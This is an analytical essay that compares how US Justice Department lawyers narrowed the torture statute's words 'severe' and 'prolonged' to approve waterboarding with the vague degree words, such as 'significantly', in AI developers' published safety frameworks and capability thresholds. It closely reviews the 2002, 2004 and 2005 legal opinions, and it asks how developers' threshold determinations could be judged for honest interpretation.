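# How US government lawyers defined waterboarding as not torture, and what it shows about the danger thresholds of AI developers

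## Two kinds of prohibition that depend on a word of degree

In August 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department told the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that waterboarding was not torture under American criminal law. In waterboarding, interrogators strap a prisoner to a board and pour water over a cloth on his face, so that he feels he is drowning. The lawyers' conclusion depended on how they read two words in the statute, "severe" and "prolonged".

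Several companies that build advanced AI models have published policies that also depend on words of degree, such as "significantly" and "meaningful". The policies describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company would then take. Usually the company that built the model also decides whether it fits the description. This raises the question of whether people tend to read such words narrowly when a broad reading would be against their interests. The comparison is only about how people apply definitions. It does not equate AI developers with torturers or assume that the developers have narrowed any definition.

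### The two definitions

Congress enacted the torture statute, sections 2340 and 2340A of title 18 of the US Code, in 1994. Under the official text, govinfo's *Chapter 113C—Torture*, a person commits torture when, with official authority ("under the color of law"), he does something "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on someone in his custody. Congress did not define severe physical pain. It defined severe mental pain as "prolonged mental harm" resulting from one of four causes, including a threat of imminent death, but did not specify how long the harm must last to count as prolonged.

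The AI counterpart is in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The policy lists abilities that call for stronger precautions. The first is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Parts of this are fairly exact. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. But "significantly" is not exact. A textbook would help a chemistry student a little, an experienced weapons maker working beside him would help him enormously, and the threshold is at some unspecified point between the two.

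A word that sets a degree in this way is an open-ended qualifier. A definition can make such a word more precise. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also uses "severe", but a footnote defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The thresholds that rely on this definition are less precise, because they depend on whether a model "significantly" or "meaningfully" adds to the risk of such harm.

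### What follows when the definition applies

A conviction under the torture statute carries up to 20 years in prison, and life imprisonment or the death penalty if the victim dies. The statute covers only acts committed outside the United States, by an American or by anyone later found on US soil.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold carries no criminal penalty. Instead, the company has undertaken to maintain protections: classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI's consequences are harsher on paper. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards before release at the High level and during development at the Critical level. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.

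The two kinds of rule also differ in timing. A prosecutor applies the torture statute to something that has already happened, while a developer applies a threshold to a model it is still building or about to release. The difference is smaller when an official asks a lawyer, before acting, whether the statute covers what he plans to do. In the US government, such questions go to the Office of Legal Counsel.

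### The Office of Legal Counsel

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is the part of the Justice Department that tells the President and federal agencies what the law allows, and the executive branch treats its opinions as binding. In *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), a memorandum to OLC staff, the office's acting head, David Barron, described its advice as "controlling" and wrote that on the many questions unlikely ever to reach a court, the office "may effectively be the final word". A law review study, *The Office of Legal Counsel*, lists the Pentagon and the CIA among the agencies that treat the opinions as binding precedent.

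This protects officials in practice because torture under the statute is a federal crime, and the Justice Department brings federal prosecutions. To charge an interrogator who had relied on an OLC opinion, the department would have to ask a jury to convict him of something it had told his agency was lawful. Victims cannot sue under the torture statute either, because Congress specified that it creates no right enforceable in a civil case. An opinion gives less protection than a pardon, since courts do not have to follow it and the office can withdraw it later. But an official who has one when he decides whether to go ahead has most of the assurance that the government can give him.

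### Safety frameworks, thresholds and determinations

AI developers have built procedures that do a job similar to the Justice Department's. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published its first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies. METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found twelve, from companies including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

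Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards, which are security against theft, barriers to misuse, and oversight of the model's behaviour. Somebody then has to decide formally whether a given model has reached that level, and this decision is called the determination. Developers commonly announce it in a system card, the report that comes out with a new model and gives its test results.

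To determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model within its framework's scope before release. The company has chosen in advance the scores that suggest a threshold may be near. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. The scores alone do not decide the finding, which under the framework also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The committee's recommendations go to the company's leadership, which can accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

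A company does not always interpret open wording in the way that suits it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

For about their first two years, the frameworks were voluntary. California changed this with Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, under which a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it defines and assesses its thresholds, though the developer still chooses the wording. The documents that people argue about may not be the ones the law covers. Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance frameworks.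 OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice. If Anthropic misread "significantly help" in its own policy, it would have broken a public promise, but whether it had also broken the law would depend on the relevant compliance framework.

### Interpretation, narrowing and amendment

Critics who dislike a determination often accuse the developer of moving the line. That accusation can mean several things, some worse than others.

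A lawyer who interprets a vague word honestly can still arrive at the answer his client wanted. Barron's memorandum told OLC lawyers to give their "best understanding" of the law and not merely "an advocate's defense" of what an agency proposes. This instruction is sound, but it does not produce a single right answer. Goldsmith (2018), who headed the office in 2003 and 2004, discussed the problem in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the "Best View"*. He was replying to Bob Bauer, a White House Counsel under President Obama, who had argued that in a national security crisis lawyers should be content with a reasonable position that supports the President's policy, provided they hold it in good faith and state it publicly. Goldsmith doubted that this standard would work any better, but he granted Bauer's point that the "best view" is often indeterminate. Lawyers disagree about which sources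 count, and some of their disagreements about law are really about policy. The office's own guidance on reading the Constitution also changed between 2005 and 2010 in a way that would often change the answer.

Narrowing means reading or rewriting a definition so that it excludes a case its ordinary meaning would cover. The standard example is the OLC's first opinion of August 2002, which defined "severe" pain as pain like that of organ failure or death. The office gave up that reading in the opinion that replaced it, the Department of Justice's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A*. Narrowing by interpretation is hard to catch because the text stays the same. The public goes on reading "severe" in its usual sense while officials act on another, and the OLC does not publish opinions that would reveal classified information.

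An open amendment changes the text where everyone can see it. In October 2004, Congress changed the torture statute's definition of "United States" from all areas under US jurisdiction to a list of states, territories and possessions. More places now count as "outside the United States", where the statute applies. Anthropic's policy has a changelog, and the company posts earlier versions on its website with marked-up comparisons (Anthropic 2026). The company's board has to approve each change.

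An amendment can also narrow a prohibition. If a developer rewrites a threshold a month before a model would have crossed it, the model may avoid the threshold even though the change is public. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, since most of the document dated from 2023 and OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But publishing an amendment guarantees only that outsiders can compare the old rule with the new one, not that they will.

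It would be unfair to judge the lawyers and the AI developers by quite the same standard. American courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a lawyer has a respectable reason to read "severe" strictly. No such principle applies to a safety threshold, where caution means treating a doubtful case as over the line. OpenAI's framework, for example, treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on what the model can do.

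### What to ask of each case

The ideal test of whether someone interpreted a word honestly is whether they would have given it the same meaning if their client had hoped for the opposite answer. Nobody can run that test, so this report uses five questions about the circumstances instead.

Both prohibitions depend on words that are open to interpretation. In the torture statute these were "severe" and "prolonged", and in Anthropic's weapons threshold the main one is "significantly". If a disputed case falls under a part of the definition that is not open to interpretation, the person who allowed it was disregarding the rule, which is a different charge from misinterpreting it.

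The people who interpret a word of degree are rarely completely independent. Under Barron's memorandum, the OLC has the task of helping the President pursue his aims within the law, which no court has. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls on what the policy means and also approves decisions to release models. Since nearly every interpreter has some stake in the answer, it is more useful to ask how close the interpreter was to the people waiting for it than whether he was independent.

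It also matters whether the people interpreting the word already had the conduct or the model in front of them. The OLC reasonably prefers concrete proposals to abstract questions, because specific facts make legal analysis more rigorous. But someone who has seen the proposal also knows which interpretation would let it proceed. It therefore helps to check what the same people said about the word before they had a particular case to decide. Test scores that a developer fixes in advance are useful partly because they provide such a record.

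A reader can take the meaning of a word of degree from ordinary usage, another law, a technical test or a survey of colleagues, and some of these sources have much more to do with the rule's purpose than others. Anthropic, for instance, states that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and not in any statutory sense, so a critic can hold the company to the plain meaning.

Finally, within the executive branch, the President or a later head of the OLC can overrule the reading. Courts could in principle, if a case ever reached them. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so it can overrule a cautious reading as easily as a lax one. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and they inform the board afterwards. The board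 must approve beforehand only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Outside reviewers, when Anthropic brings them in, may publish their disagreement but cannot reverse the decision.

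## The August 2002 opinions that found waterboarding lawful

The two opinions of 1 August 2002 began with a question about one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA believed to be one of al-Qaeda's highest-ranking members. He had been in American custody since the spring. His interrogators were certain that he was withholding information about planned attacks, and the agency proposed ten harsher techniques, building up to the waterboard. On 24 and 26 July the OLC told the agency orally that it could lawfully use them, and it issued its written reasoning a week later.

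The Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), addressed to White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales, interpreted the torture statute in general. The office's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), addressed to John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel, applied that interpretation to Zubaydah's interrogation. Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed both opinions, and John Yoo, one of his deputies, was the main drafter of the Gonzales opinion. The Office of Professional Responsibility's *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), a report by the Justice Department unit that polices its lawyers' conduct, contains many of the emails, drafts and interviews related to the opinions.

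### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The Office of Legal Counsel divided the torture statute into five elements. The CIA asked the lawyers to assume that Zubaydah was outside the United States, that he was in American custody, and that his interrogators were acting under colour of law, which satisfied three of the elements. The lawyers' conclusion therefore depended on the other two, whether the interrogators would inflict severe pain or suffering and whether they would specifically intend to.

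The statute lists four causes of "prolonged mental harm": severe physical pain or the threat of it; drugs or other procedures "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality"; a threat of imminent death; and a threat to do any of these things to somebody else. The lawyers treated the list as complete, which was reasonable because Congress had put no catch-all at the end.

### From severe pain to organ failure

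Congress did not define "severe", so the lawyers began with dictionaries. They found definitions such as "hard to endure" and concluded that severe pain is pain so intense that the subject finds it difficult to endure, which is close to how most people use the word.

The Office of Legal Counsel then looked for the phrase "severe pain" in other federal laws and found it in several on health benefits. Those laws define an emergency medical condition as one with acute symptoms, "including severe pain", that would lead a sensible layperson to expect that, without immediate treatment, the patient would face serious jeopardy to his health, serious impairment of bodily functions, or serious dysfunction of an organ. The office admitted that these laws "address a substantially different subject", but still took them to show that severe pain must reach the level associated with "death, organ failure,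 or serious impairment of body functions".

The health-benefits laws don't support this. They list severe pain as one symptom that gives a person good reason to seek help, but they don't specify how bad the pain must be. The lawyers measured pain by the danger it might indicate, but pain can be severe without that danger. Someone doubled up with stomach pain may reasonably fear a burst appendix. If the doctors find only indigestion, the pain was still severe even though no organ was failing.

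The lawyers also changed the wording Congress had used. They replaced "serious jeopardy" to health with "death", serious dysfunction of an organ with organ failure, and, in some passages, serious impairment of bodily functions with permanent damage. Yoo told the Office of Professional Responsibility that he had only been paraphrasing and had not meant to set a higher standard. The office did not believe him, because the new wording described more severe harm.

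The comparison to the pain of death or organ failure is not much use even as a rule of thumb. When the investigators asked Yoo to describe the pain of death, he answered, "I assume that's very painful, but I don't know." Many ways of dying and many kinds of organ failure involve no pain, which is why Steven Bradbury, a later senior lawyer in the office, called the comparison "fairly meaningless". An interrogator might also take it as permission to inflict any pain that stops short of injury. Bybee protested that "no rational interrogator" would do so, but earlier drafts had come close to that position by counting pain only if it was "likely to be accompanied by serious physical injury", such as broken bones.

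The history of the torture statute offered better evidence about the degree of pain. The statute carries out the United Nations Convention Against Torture. When the Reagan administration sent that treaty to the Senate, it proposed to limit torture to "excruciating and agonizing" pain. Critics objected that this threshold was too high, the administration of the first President Bush dropped the phrase, and the Senate ratified the treaty without it. The government had therefore proposed a stricter standard than "severe" and then abandoned it. The lawyers knew this history but wrote that the Reagan wording was "in substance not different" from the wording that replaced it.

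The lawyers' handling of an Israeli case is harder to excuse. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court banned five interrogation methods, including violent shaking, without deciding whether they amounted to torture. Yoo asked a junior colleague whether the judgment contained "some language" they could characterise as showing that the judges did not consider the methods torture. "Unfortunately, no," the colleague replied. The signed opinion acknowledges that the court made no express finding, but then describes the judgment as "best read as indicating" that the methods were not torture.

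The organ-failure standard became notorious, but a footnote mattered more to the approval of waterboarding. Congress had written "pain or suffering", which could cover severe physical suffering without pain. Being unable to breathe is an obvious example. The lawyers rejected this reading. They argued that dictionaries define pain and suffering in terms of each other, and they found it "difficult to conceive" of severe physical suffering that did not involve severe physical pain.

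### Mental harm that lasts for months

The lawyers reasoned that prolonged mental harm has to last for some time, because to prolong something is to draw it out. The strain of a long police interrogation would not be enough. Post-traumatic stress disorder, "which can last months or even years", and chronic depression might qualify.

The body of the opinion uses months and years to describe how long one disorder can last, but the opening summary applies them to the harm that the statute requires, which must be "of significant duration, e.g., lasting for months or even years". Strictly, "e.g." makes this only an example, so a breakdown that cleared up in three weeks might still qualify, but few readers of the summary would have taken it that way. The lawyers also had no outside source for the figure. They noted that the phrase "prolonged mental harm" appears nowhere else in the US Code and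 does not appear in the relevant medical literature.

Congress is partly responsible for this. It decided that terror during the act, however extreme, is not severe mental pain unless lasting harm follows. Any honest lawyer would have had to decide how long the harm must last to qualify.

### Intent, and the value of asking an expert

The lawyers took "specifically intended" to mean that severe pain must be the defendant's "precise objective", and that knowing it will happen is not enough. They borrowed a Supreme Court example in which a man robs a bank at gunpoint and then lingers, hoping to be arrested and treated for alcoholism in prison. He takes the money knowingly but does not intend to keep it. By the same logic, an interrogator who wants information does not specifically intend to cause agony, even if he knows his method will cause it. The lawyers added that this point was theoretical,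 because a jury would very likely infer the intent from the knowledge.

Good faith mattered more in practice. The lawyers wrote that an interrogator lacks the intent required for torture if he honestly believes that his methods will not cause severe pain or prolonged harm. In their view, the belief need not be reasonable, though an unreasonable one is harder to prove. They also wrote that, for mental pain, he must intend the lasting harm itself, and that intending to make the prisoner think he is about to die is not enough. They said he could show good faith by surveying the professional literature, consulting experts and reviewing past experience.

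This advice was valuable to an agency that had not yet started waterboarding. If it consulted some experts beforehand and heard nothing alarming, it would already have a defence. The Office of Professional Responsibility pointed out that the argument relied on two mail fraud cases and one about failure to file tax returns, and that a court might refuse to extend the defence to a crime of violence. The lawyers did not mention that prosecutors can also defeat the defence by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided finding out the facts. Bybee answered that Gonzales, a former judge of the Texas Supreme Court, would already have known this.

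### Defences in case the reading failed

Two further parts of the Gonzales opinion, on presidential power and criminal defences, deal with an interrogator whose conduct does amount to torture. Both were added late. On 13 July the Justice Department's Criminal Division refused to promise the CIA in advance that it would not prosecute. On 15 July Yoo was still telling his colleague that he did not plan to discuss either subject. He met officials at the White House on the 16th, and on the 17th he and his colleague began writing about both. Patrick Philbin, another of Bybee's deputies, recalled that he advised Yoo to take the new parts out and that Yoo replied, "they want it in there". Yoo recalled that the lawyers had felt something was missing.

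In the part on presidential power, the lawyers argued that the President, as Commander in Chief, controls the interrogation of captured enemies, and that Congress cannot regulate it, just as it cannot direct troop movements. The torture statute would therefore not apply to interrogations under that authority. The lawyers did not discuss the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress "make Rules concerning Captures on Land and Water", or the leading Supreme Court case on conflicts between the President and Congress.

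The part on defences deals mainly with necessity, the plea that an act prevented a greater evil. An interrogator might plead, for example, that he hurt one man to save thousands. Under the Convention Against Torture, no exceptional circumstances can justify torture, but Congress had not copied that sentence into the statute, and the lawyers inferred that Congress had left the defence open. They missed a Supreme Court decision from the previous year, in which the justices treated as unsettled whether federal courts can recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not enacted. The lawyers then made a similar argument for self-defence, because a person may use force to protect others from attack.

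The self-defence argument led the lawyers to read "imminent" in two ways. When they interpreted "threat of imminent death" in the torture statute, they took it to mean almost immediate. When they discussed self-defence, where that strict reading would have hurt the interrogator, they warned that it would be "a mistake" to equate imminence with timing. The Office of Professional Responsibility observed that an interrogator's threat could then be imminent enough to justify the prisoner in killing him and still not be a threat of imminent death. The lawyers cited the same treatise for both readings, each of which favoured the interrogator.

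### The waterboard

The Rizzo opinion starts from the CIA's description of the procedure and does not rely on presidential power, necessity or self-defence. Interrogators would strap Zubaydah to a sloping bench with his feet raised, and lower a cloth over his nose and mouth while pouring water on it from a height of one to two feet. The wet cloth would restrict his breathing for 20 to 40 seconds, raising the carbon dioxide in his blood and making him feel that he was suffocating. They would then lift the cloth, let him take three or four breaths, and perhaps begin again. One application would probably last no more than 20 minutes. The CIA explained that the sensation of drowning is automatic, and that a person cannot control it even if he knows he is not drowning.

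The Office of Legal Counsel accepted the CIA's word that waterboarding did no physical harm and concluded that it caused no physical pain. Because the office had already decided that pain and suffering were a single concept, it concluded that waterboarding caused no physical suffering either. The lawyers added that even if suffering were considered separately, the waterboard was "simply a controlled acute episode" and lacked the "protracted period of time generally given to suffering". They were applying a requirement to physical suffering similar to the word "prolonged", which Congress had written only into its definition of mental pain.

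The comparison with organ failure, which the lawyers took from health-benefits laws, therefore hardly mattered to this result. If a procedure causes no pain, it is lawful on any reading of "severe pain", including the ordinary dictionary one, so the lawyers could have approved the waterboard without citing those laws.

The lawyers accepted that waterboarding "constitutes a threat of imminent death", the third of the four causes of mental harm that Congress listed. They reasoned that anyone reasonable in Zubaydah's position would feel that he was drowning and would not know that medical staff were standing by. But the harm also had to be prolonged, and the lawyers relied on the CIA's forecast that it would not be. The CIA reported that relief came almost as soon as the cloth was removed. Without prolonged harm, the lawyers concluded, there was no severe mental pain and therefore no torture.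 They added that because the CIA had consulted so widely, its interrogators would believe in good faith that no lasting harm would follow, and so would also lack the necessary intent.

Whether it was legal to make a man believe he was about to die therefore depended on a prediction of his mental health months later.

### Trainees and prisoners

Most of the evidence for that prediction came from SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape), the American military training programme in which instructors put service members through harsh interrogation techniques to teach them to resist. The CIA supplied Air Force figures for 26,829 students between 1992 and 2001. Of these students, 4.3 percent had contact with psychology services, and 3.2 percent of that group left the course for psychological reasons, which is about 37 people, or 0.14 percent of all students. An official who had trained 10,000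 students knew of two who dropped out after going through the techniques.

These numbers do not cover waterboarding. The person who supplied the Air Force figures had experience with all the proposed techniques except two, the waterboard and confining Zubaydah in a box with an insect. Nobody had surveyed former students. He inferred that lasting effects were minimal from end-of-course debriefings and the scarcity of complaints. For the waterboard, the lawyers had reports from the Navy, which still used it in training. The CIA's psychologists at the interrogation site, who knew the Navy's training, had come across no significant long-term effects, and one official had watched the procedure ten or twelve times.

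The CIA's inspector general reviewed the programme in 2004 and found this evidence even weaker. SERE instructors had used the waterboard only as a demonstration, on a very small number of students in each class. The services other than the Navy had stopped using it because of its "dramatic effect" on students. The OLC, however, had heard that they stopped because the technique was so successful, not because they were concerned about harm. The CIA's medical office complained that nobody had consulted it on the risks. It considered the psychologists' expertise with the waterboard "probably misrepresented", and the training so unlike what the CIA later did that the comparison was "almost irrelevant".

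Even good Navy data would have been weak evidence of how waterboarding would affect a prisoner. A trainee knows that he is on a course, that the instructors are on his side and that he will go home afterwards. He can also drop out, as a few did. The lasting harm from a threat of death presumably depends on whether the victim believes it. The lawyers had recognized this a few paragraphs earlier, when they found that the waterboard threatened imminent death because Zubaydah would not know about the precautions. Yet they based their prediction of how he would recover on trainees who did know about them.

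A CIA assessment also gave the lawyers some reason to expect that Zubaydah would not suffer lasting harm. It described him as "remarkably resilient", with no history of psychiatric trouble, and the experts had advised that healthy people were less likely to suffer such harm. That is a fair consideration, but the assessment, like every other fact in the opinion, came from the agency that was waiting for the lawyers' answer.

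Published research suggested more caution. Wallach (2007), in *Drop by Drop*, cites a 1997 study by Colin Bouwer and Dan Stein in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*. They found that patients with panic disorder were more likely than other psychiatric patients to have experienced traumatic suffocation, either by accident or under torture. One man had been a political prisoner at 18, when his captors repeatedly put a wet bag over his head. He began having panic attacks about two years later. The study doesn't show how many people fall ill after such treatment, so it could not have shown what would happen to Zubaydah. But the CIA had told the lawyers that its literature search found no empirical data on any of the techniques except sleep deprivation.

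The OLC gave itself some protection by limiting its advice to the facts the CIA supplied. One was that repetition would "not be substantial", because the techniques lose their effect when repeated. KPBS (2009), a public broadcaster, reported from the inspector general's review that interrogators waterboarded Zubaydah at least 83 times in one month. On a strict reading, the opinion therefore did not cover what the CIA did. After many sessions the team was ready to stop, but senior officials in Washington insisted that Zubaydah was still holding out and ordered more. The officials changed their minds after watching a session.

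### What American courts had done before

The lawyers closed the Rizzo opinion by warning, correctly, that no court had yet interpreted the torture statute and no prosecutor had used it. They did not mention that the United States had been punishing people for water torture under other laws for a hundred years.

American soldiers used what they called the "water cure" in the Philippines during the war of 1899 to 1902. Courts-martial convicted five Army officers for it, according to *Everything Old Is New Again II* (2012), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris. One of the authorities who reviewed the cases called the method torture. Major Edwin Glenn was among the five convicted, and a lieutenant tried on the same kind of charge in the same month was acquitted.

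After the Second World War, American military commissions tried Japanese soldiers for crimes that included torturing Allied prisoners with water. In one common form, the interrogators tied the prisoner on his back, laid a cloth over his nose and mouth, and poured water on it. Captain Chase Nielsen, an airman captured after the first American bombing raid on Japan, told one of these commissions that when he was given a water cure he felt he was drowning, "just gasping between life and death". Wallach reprints his testimony.

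In 1983 the Justice Department itself charged a Texas sheriff, James Parker, and three of his deputies with civil rights violations that included using water torture to get confessions from prisoners. All four were convicted. In 1995 a federal court in Hawaii heard a civil claim by victims of the Marcos government in the Philippines. The court's list of forms of torture included a "water cure" very close to the CIA's procedure, with a cloth over the face and water poured on top.

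Wallach, a federal judge, concluded that artificial drowning by its nature violates American statutes, but that goes further than these cases allow. Congress did not pass the torture statute until 1994, and none of these courts had to decide what "severe" or "prolonged" means in it. Glenn's offence was against military discipline, and his method was to force a man's mouth open and pour water down his throat. The Japanese defendants had broken the laws of war by abusing prisoners of war, a status that the US government denied to al-Qaeda, and they often beat the prisoners as well. The appeal court in the Texas case did not describe what the sheriff's men had done with the water. None of these cases required proof of lasting mental harm. A careful lawyer could have discussed them all and still concluded that the statute did not cover waterboarding.

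The lawyers used health-benefits laws to define severe pain, but left out cases in which American judges and officers had considered near-drowning and called it torture. Those cases bear on the ordinary meaning of the words the lawyers were defining. Bybee told the investigators that he had not known of this history and would have included it if he had. He thought the cases were obscure and would have expected the CIA to tell him about them. The Office of Professional Responsibility did not accept that they were hard to find.

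### The lawyers' defence

Yoo and Bybee maintained that nobody had pressed them for a particular answer and that they had read the law fairly and objectively. But Rizzo said that the CIA wanted the greatest possible legal protection for its officers and that there was never any doubt Yoo would approve the waterboard. Neither account settles whether the legal reading was right, and Yoo and Bybee had serious legal arguments.

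The lawyers argued that Congress had criminalized only extreme acts. The Convention Against Torture separates torture from "cruel, inhuman or degrading" treatment and requires criminal penalties only for torture, so a great deal of brutal treatment does not legally count as torture. Even the lawyers' critics in the Justice Department called this uncontroversial. But it does not settle whether waterboarding is torture, because convincing a bound man that he is drowning could reasonably count as an extreme act.

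Bybee also stressed that the office had a practical question to answer, because the client wanted to know where the line lay. American officials had worried when the treaty was drafted that its terms might be too vague for criminal law. He said the lawyers were "struggling" to find a meaning "that we can work with" and could not treat the matter as "a philosophical nicety". An interrogator who risks 20 years in prison is entitled to know where the line is, but decided cases would have served him better, and the lawyers had some. Under a civil law with a similar definition, a federal court had found that five days of imprisonment in extremely bad conditions, with interrogation, threats and a gun pointed at the prisoner, amounted to torture. The lawyers put that case in an appendix. In the main text, they described a case of far worse brutality and suggested that courts had dealt only with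 conduct well over the line.

Bybee said that he had used the health-benefits laws as an analogy and had never claimed that Congress borrowed the phrase from them. Lawyers often do this, and courts also look to unrelated laws for the meaning of an unclear word. One federal appeals court has called the method "a relatively weak aid", and it works best when the other law defines the word or has a similar purpose. Daniel Levin, who wrote the opinion that replaced Bybee's in December 2004, agreed that it was reasonable to look at other statutes, but said that the ones Bybee's opinion used "just didn't make sense".

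## How the torture definition was repaired, and why a list of techniques replaced it

The organ-failure standard lasted less than two years. On 8 June 2004 the *Washington Post* reported on the OLC's general opinion of August 2002, and five days later published the text on its website. The White House asked Goldsmith, then head of the office, whether he could reaffirm the advice. He had already withdrawn an opinion to the Pentagon that repeated most of the same reasoning, so he concluded he could not. On 15 June he told the Attorney General that the department should withdraw the opinion, and the next day he submitted his resignation. His account of these weeks is in Document Afterlives' *DOJ Office of Professional Responsibility Report*, an online copy of the 2009 misconduct investigation.

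Goldsmith did not withdraw the second opinion of August 2002, which approved the waterboard for Abu Zubaydah. He told the investigators he found it "deeply strange" that the office had issued both opinions on the same day, since the first covered presidential power and criminal defences while the second was "hyper narrow and cautious". In July he told the CIA it could keep using nine of the ten techniques in the second opinion, all except the waterboard.

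Jack Goldsmith's successor at the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), Daniel Levin, restored approval for waterboarding within a month. Levin told the Office of Professional Responsibility that his first reaction to the OLC's earlier general opinion on torture was "this is insane, who wrote this?" He also looked into the facts more carefully than his predecessors had. He was surprised to learn that nobody at the OLC had asked how the CIA kept prisoners awake for days, and he had himself waterboarded because he thought he ought to understand what he was ruling on. On 6 August 2004 he wrote to the CIA that using the waterboard on another prisoner was "a close and difficult question" but would not break any American law. He limited its use to 15 days in a month and 20 minutes a day, and promised a later opinion explaining his reasoning.

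Levin therefore approved the waterboard nearly five months before he published a new reading of the torture statute.

### Levin's definition

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004) is far better legal work than the opinion it replaced. Levin signed it on 30 December, and the office published it the same day. He left out presidential power and criminal defences, and he gave "severe" its ordinary meaning again. He rejected the comparison with organ failure and the Reagan administration's phrase "excruciating and agonizing".

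Levin did not replace them with another measure. He observed that medicine has no objective way to measure pain and depends largely on what patients report, so he could only point to cases in which courts had found torture and say that the pain must be comparable. This was honest, but it left the word about as vague as Congress had left it.

Levin left "prolonged" similarly vague. He rejected any suggestion that mental harm must last for months or years, and required only "some lasting duration". The few court decisions he found left a wide gap between them. In one, the court found prolonged harm in four men who still had nightmares and struggled to work ten years after their captor had beaten them and played Russian roulette with them. In another, gunmen had held people overnight and repeatedly threatened to kill them, but the court dismissed the claim because the victims had not alleged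 any lasting harm. A lawyer could not tell from Levin's memo whether harm lasting three weeks or three months would count as prolonged.

Levin dropped the "precise objective" test for intent and told the investigators that its results were ridiculous. Under the new opinion, a good motive did not excuse an interrogator, and his good faith counted in his favor only if he had first made a reasonable investigation.

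Of the changes to the definition, the one on physical suffering should have mattered most for waterboarding. Levin rejected the 2002 view that pain and suffering were the same thing, and concluded that suffering without pain could be torture. But he worried that a loose category of physical suffering would undermine the careful limits Congress had put on mental suffering, so he required physical suffering to be "of some extended duration or persistence as well as intensity".

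Dictionaries give this reading some support, since they define suffering as a state or as something one endures, and both imply some length of time. But Congress required duration only for mental pain, and lawyers normally assume that such a difference is deliberate. Levin had rejected the 2002 lawyers' main argument but kept a version of their fallback, that brief suffering does not count.

He also wrote in a footnote that the Office of Legal Counsel had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of prisoners and did not believe that "any of their conclusions would be different" under the new standards. Those opinions were mostly secret, so a member of the public reading the footnote in 2004 could not have known that one of the conclusions was about waterboarding.

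### The waterboard under the better definition

Bradbury, who led the office after Levin left in February 2005, wrote the promised explanation. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A to Certain Techniques* (2005), dated 10 May, he considered thirteen techniques one at a time and found all of them lawful. He said the waterboard raised the most substantial question.

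Bradbury described waterboarding frankly. He wrote that "there may be few more frightening experiences" than feeling unable to breathe, and he assumed that the prisoner could not breathe at all while the water was flowing. Interrogators might begin pouring as the prisoner breathed out, and might cup their hands round his nose and mouth if he turned his head to get air. They used salt water, because swallowing enough plain water could dilute the sodium in his blood. A doctor stood by, with emergency equipment hidden from the prisoner, in case his larynx went into spasm and he needed a hole cut in his windpipe.

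The CIA had by then agreed to tighter limits. It could waterboard a prisoner on no more than five days in a single 30-day period, in at most two sessions a day of up to two hours each. No application of water could last more than 40 seconds, no session could include more than six applications of 10 seconds or longer, and the total for a day could not exceed 12 minutes. These rules allowed up to one hour of water in a month, where Levin's letter had allowed up to five. They are the closest thing to fixed criteria in the legal record, since anyone with a stopwatch could check them. But the limit of six did not count applications shorter than 10 seconds, so interrogators could have poured water for nine seconds at a time, 80 times in a day, without breaking any of the rules.

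Bradbury then went through the statute. The CIA's medical office told him that the waterboard was not physically painful, so he concluded that it did not cause severe pain. Physical suffering was harder to rule out, and he conceded that choking "might well have an intensity approaching the degree contemplated by the statute". But the choking stopped when the water stopped, after 40 seconds at most, and Levin's opinion required duration as well as intensity. Because of that requirement, Bradbury did not have to decide whether 40 seconds without air, repeated for up to 12 minutes a day, is severe suffering.

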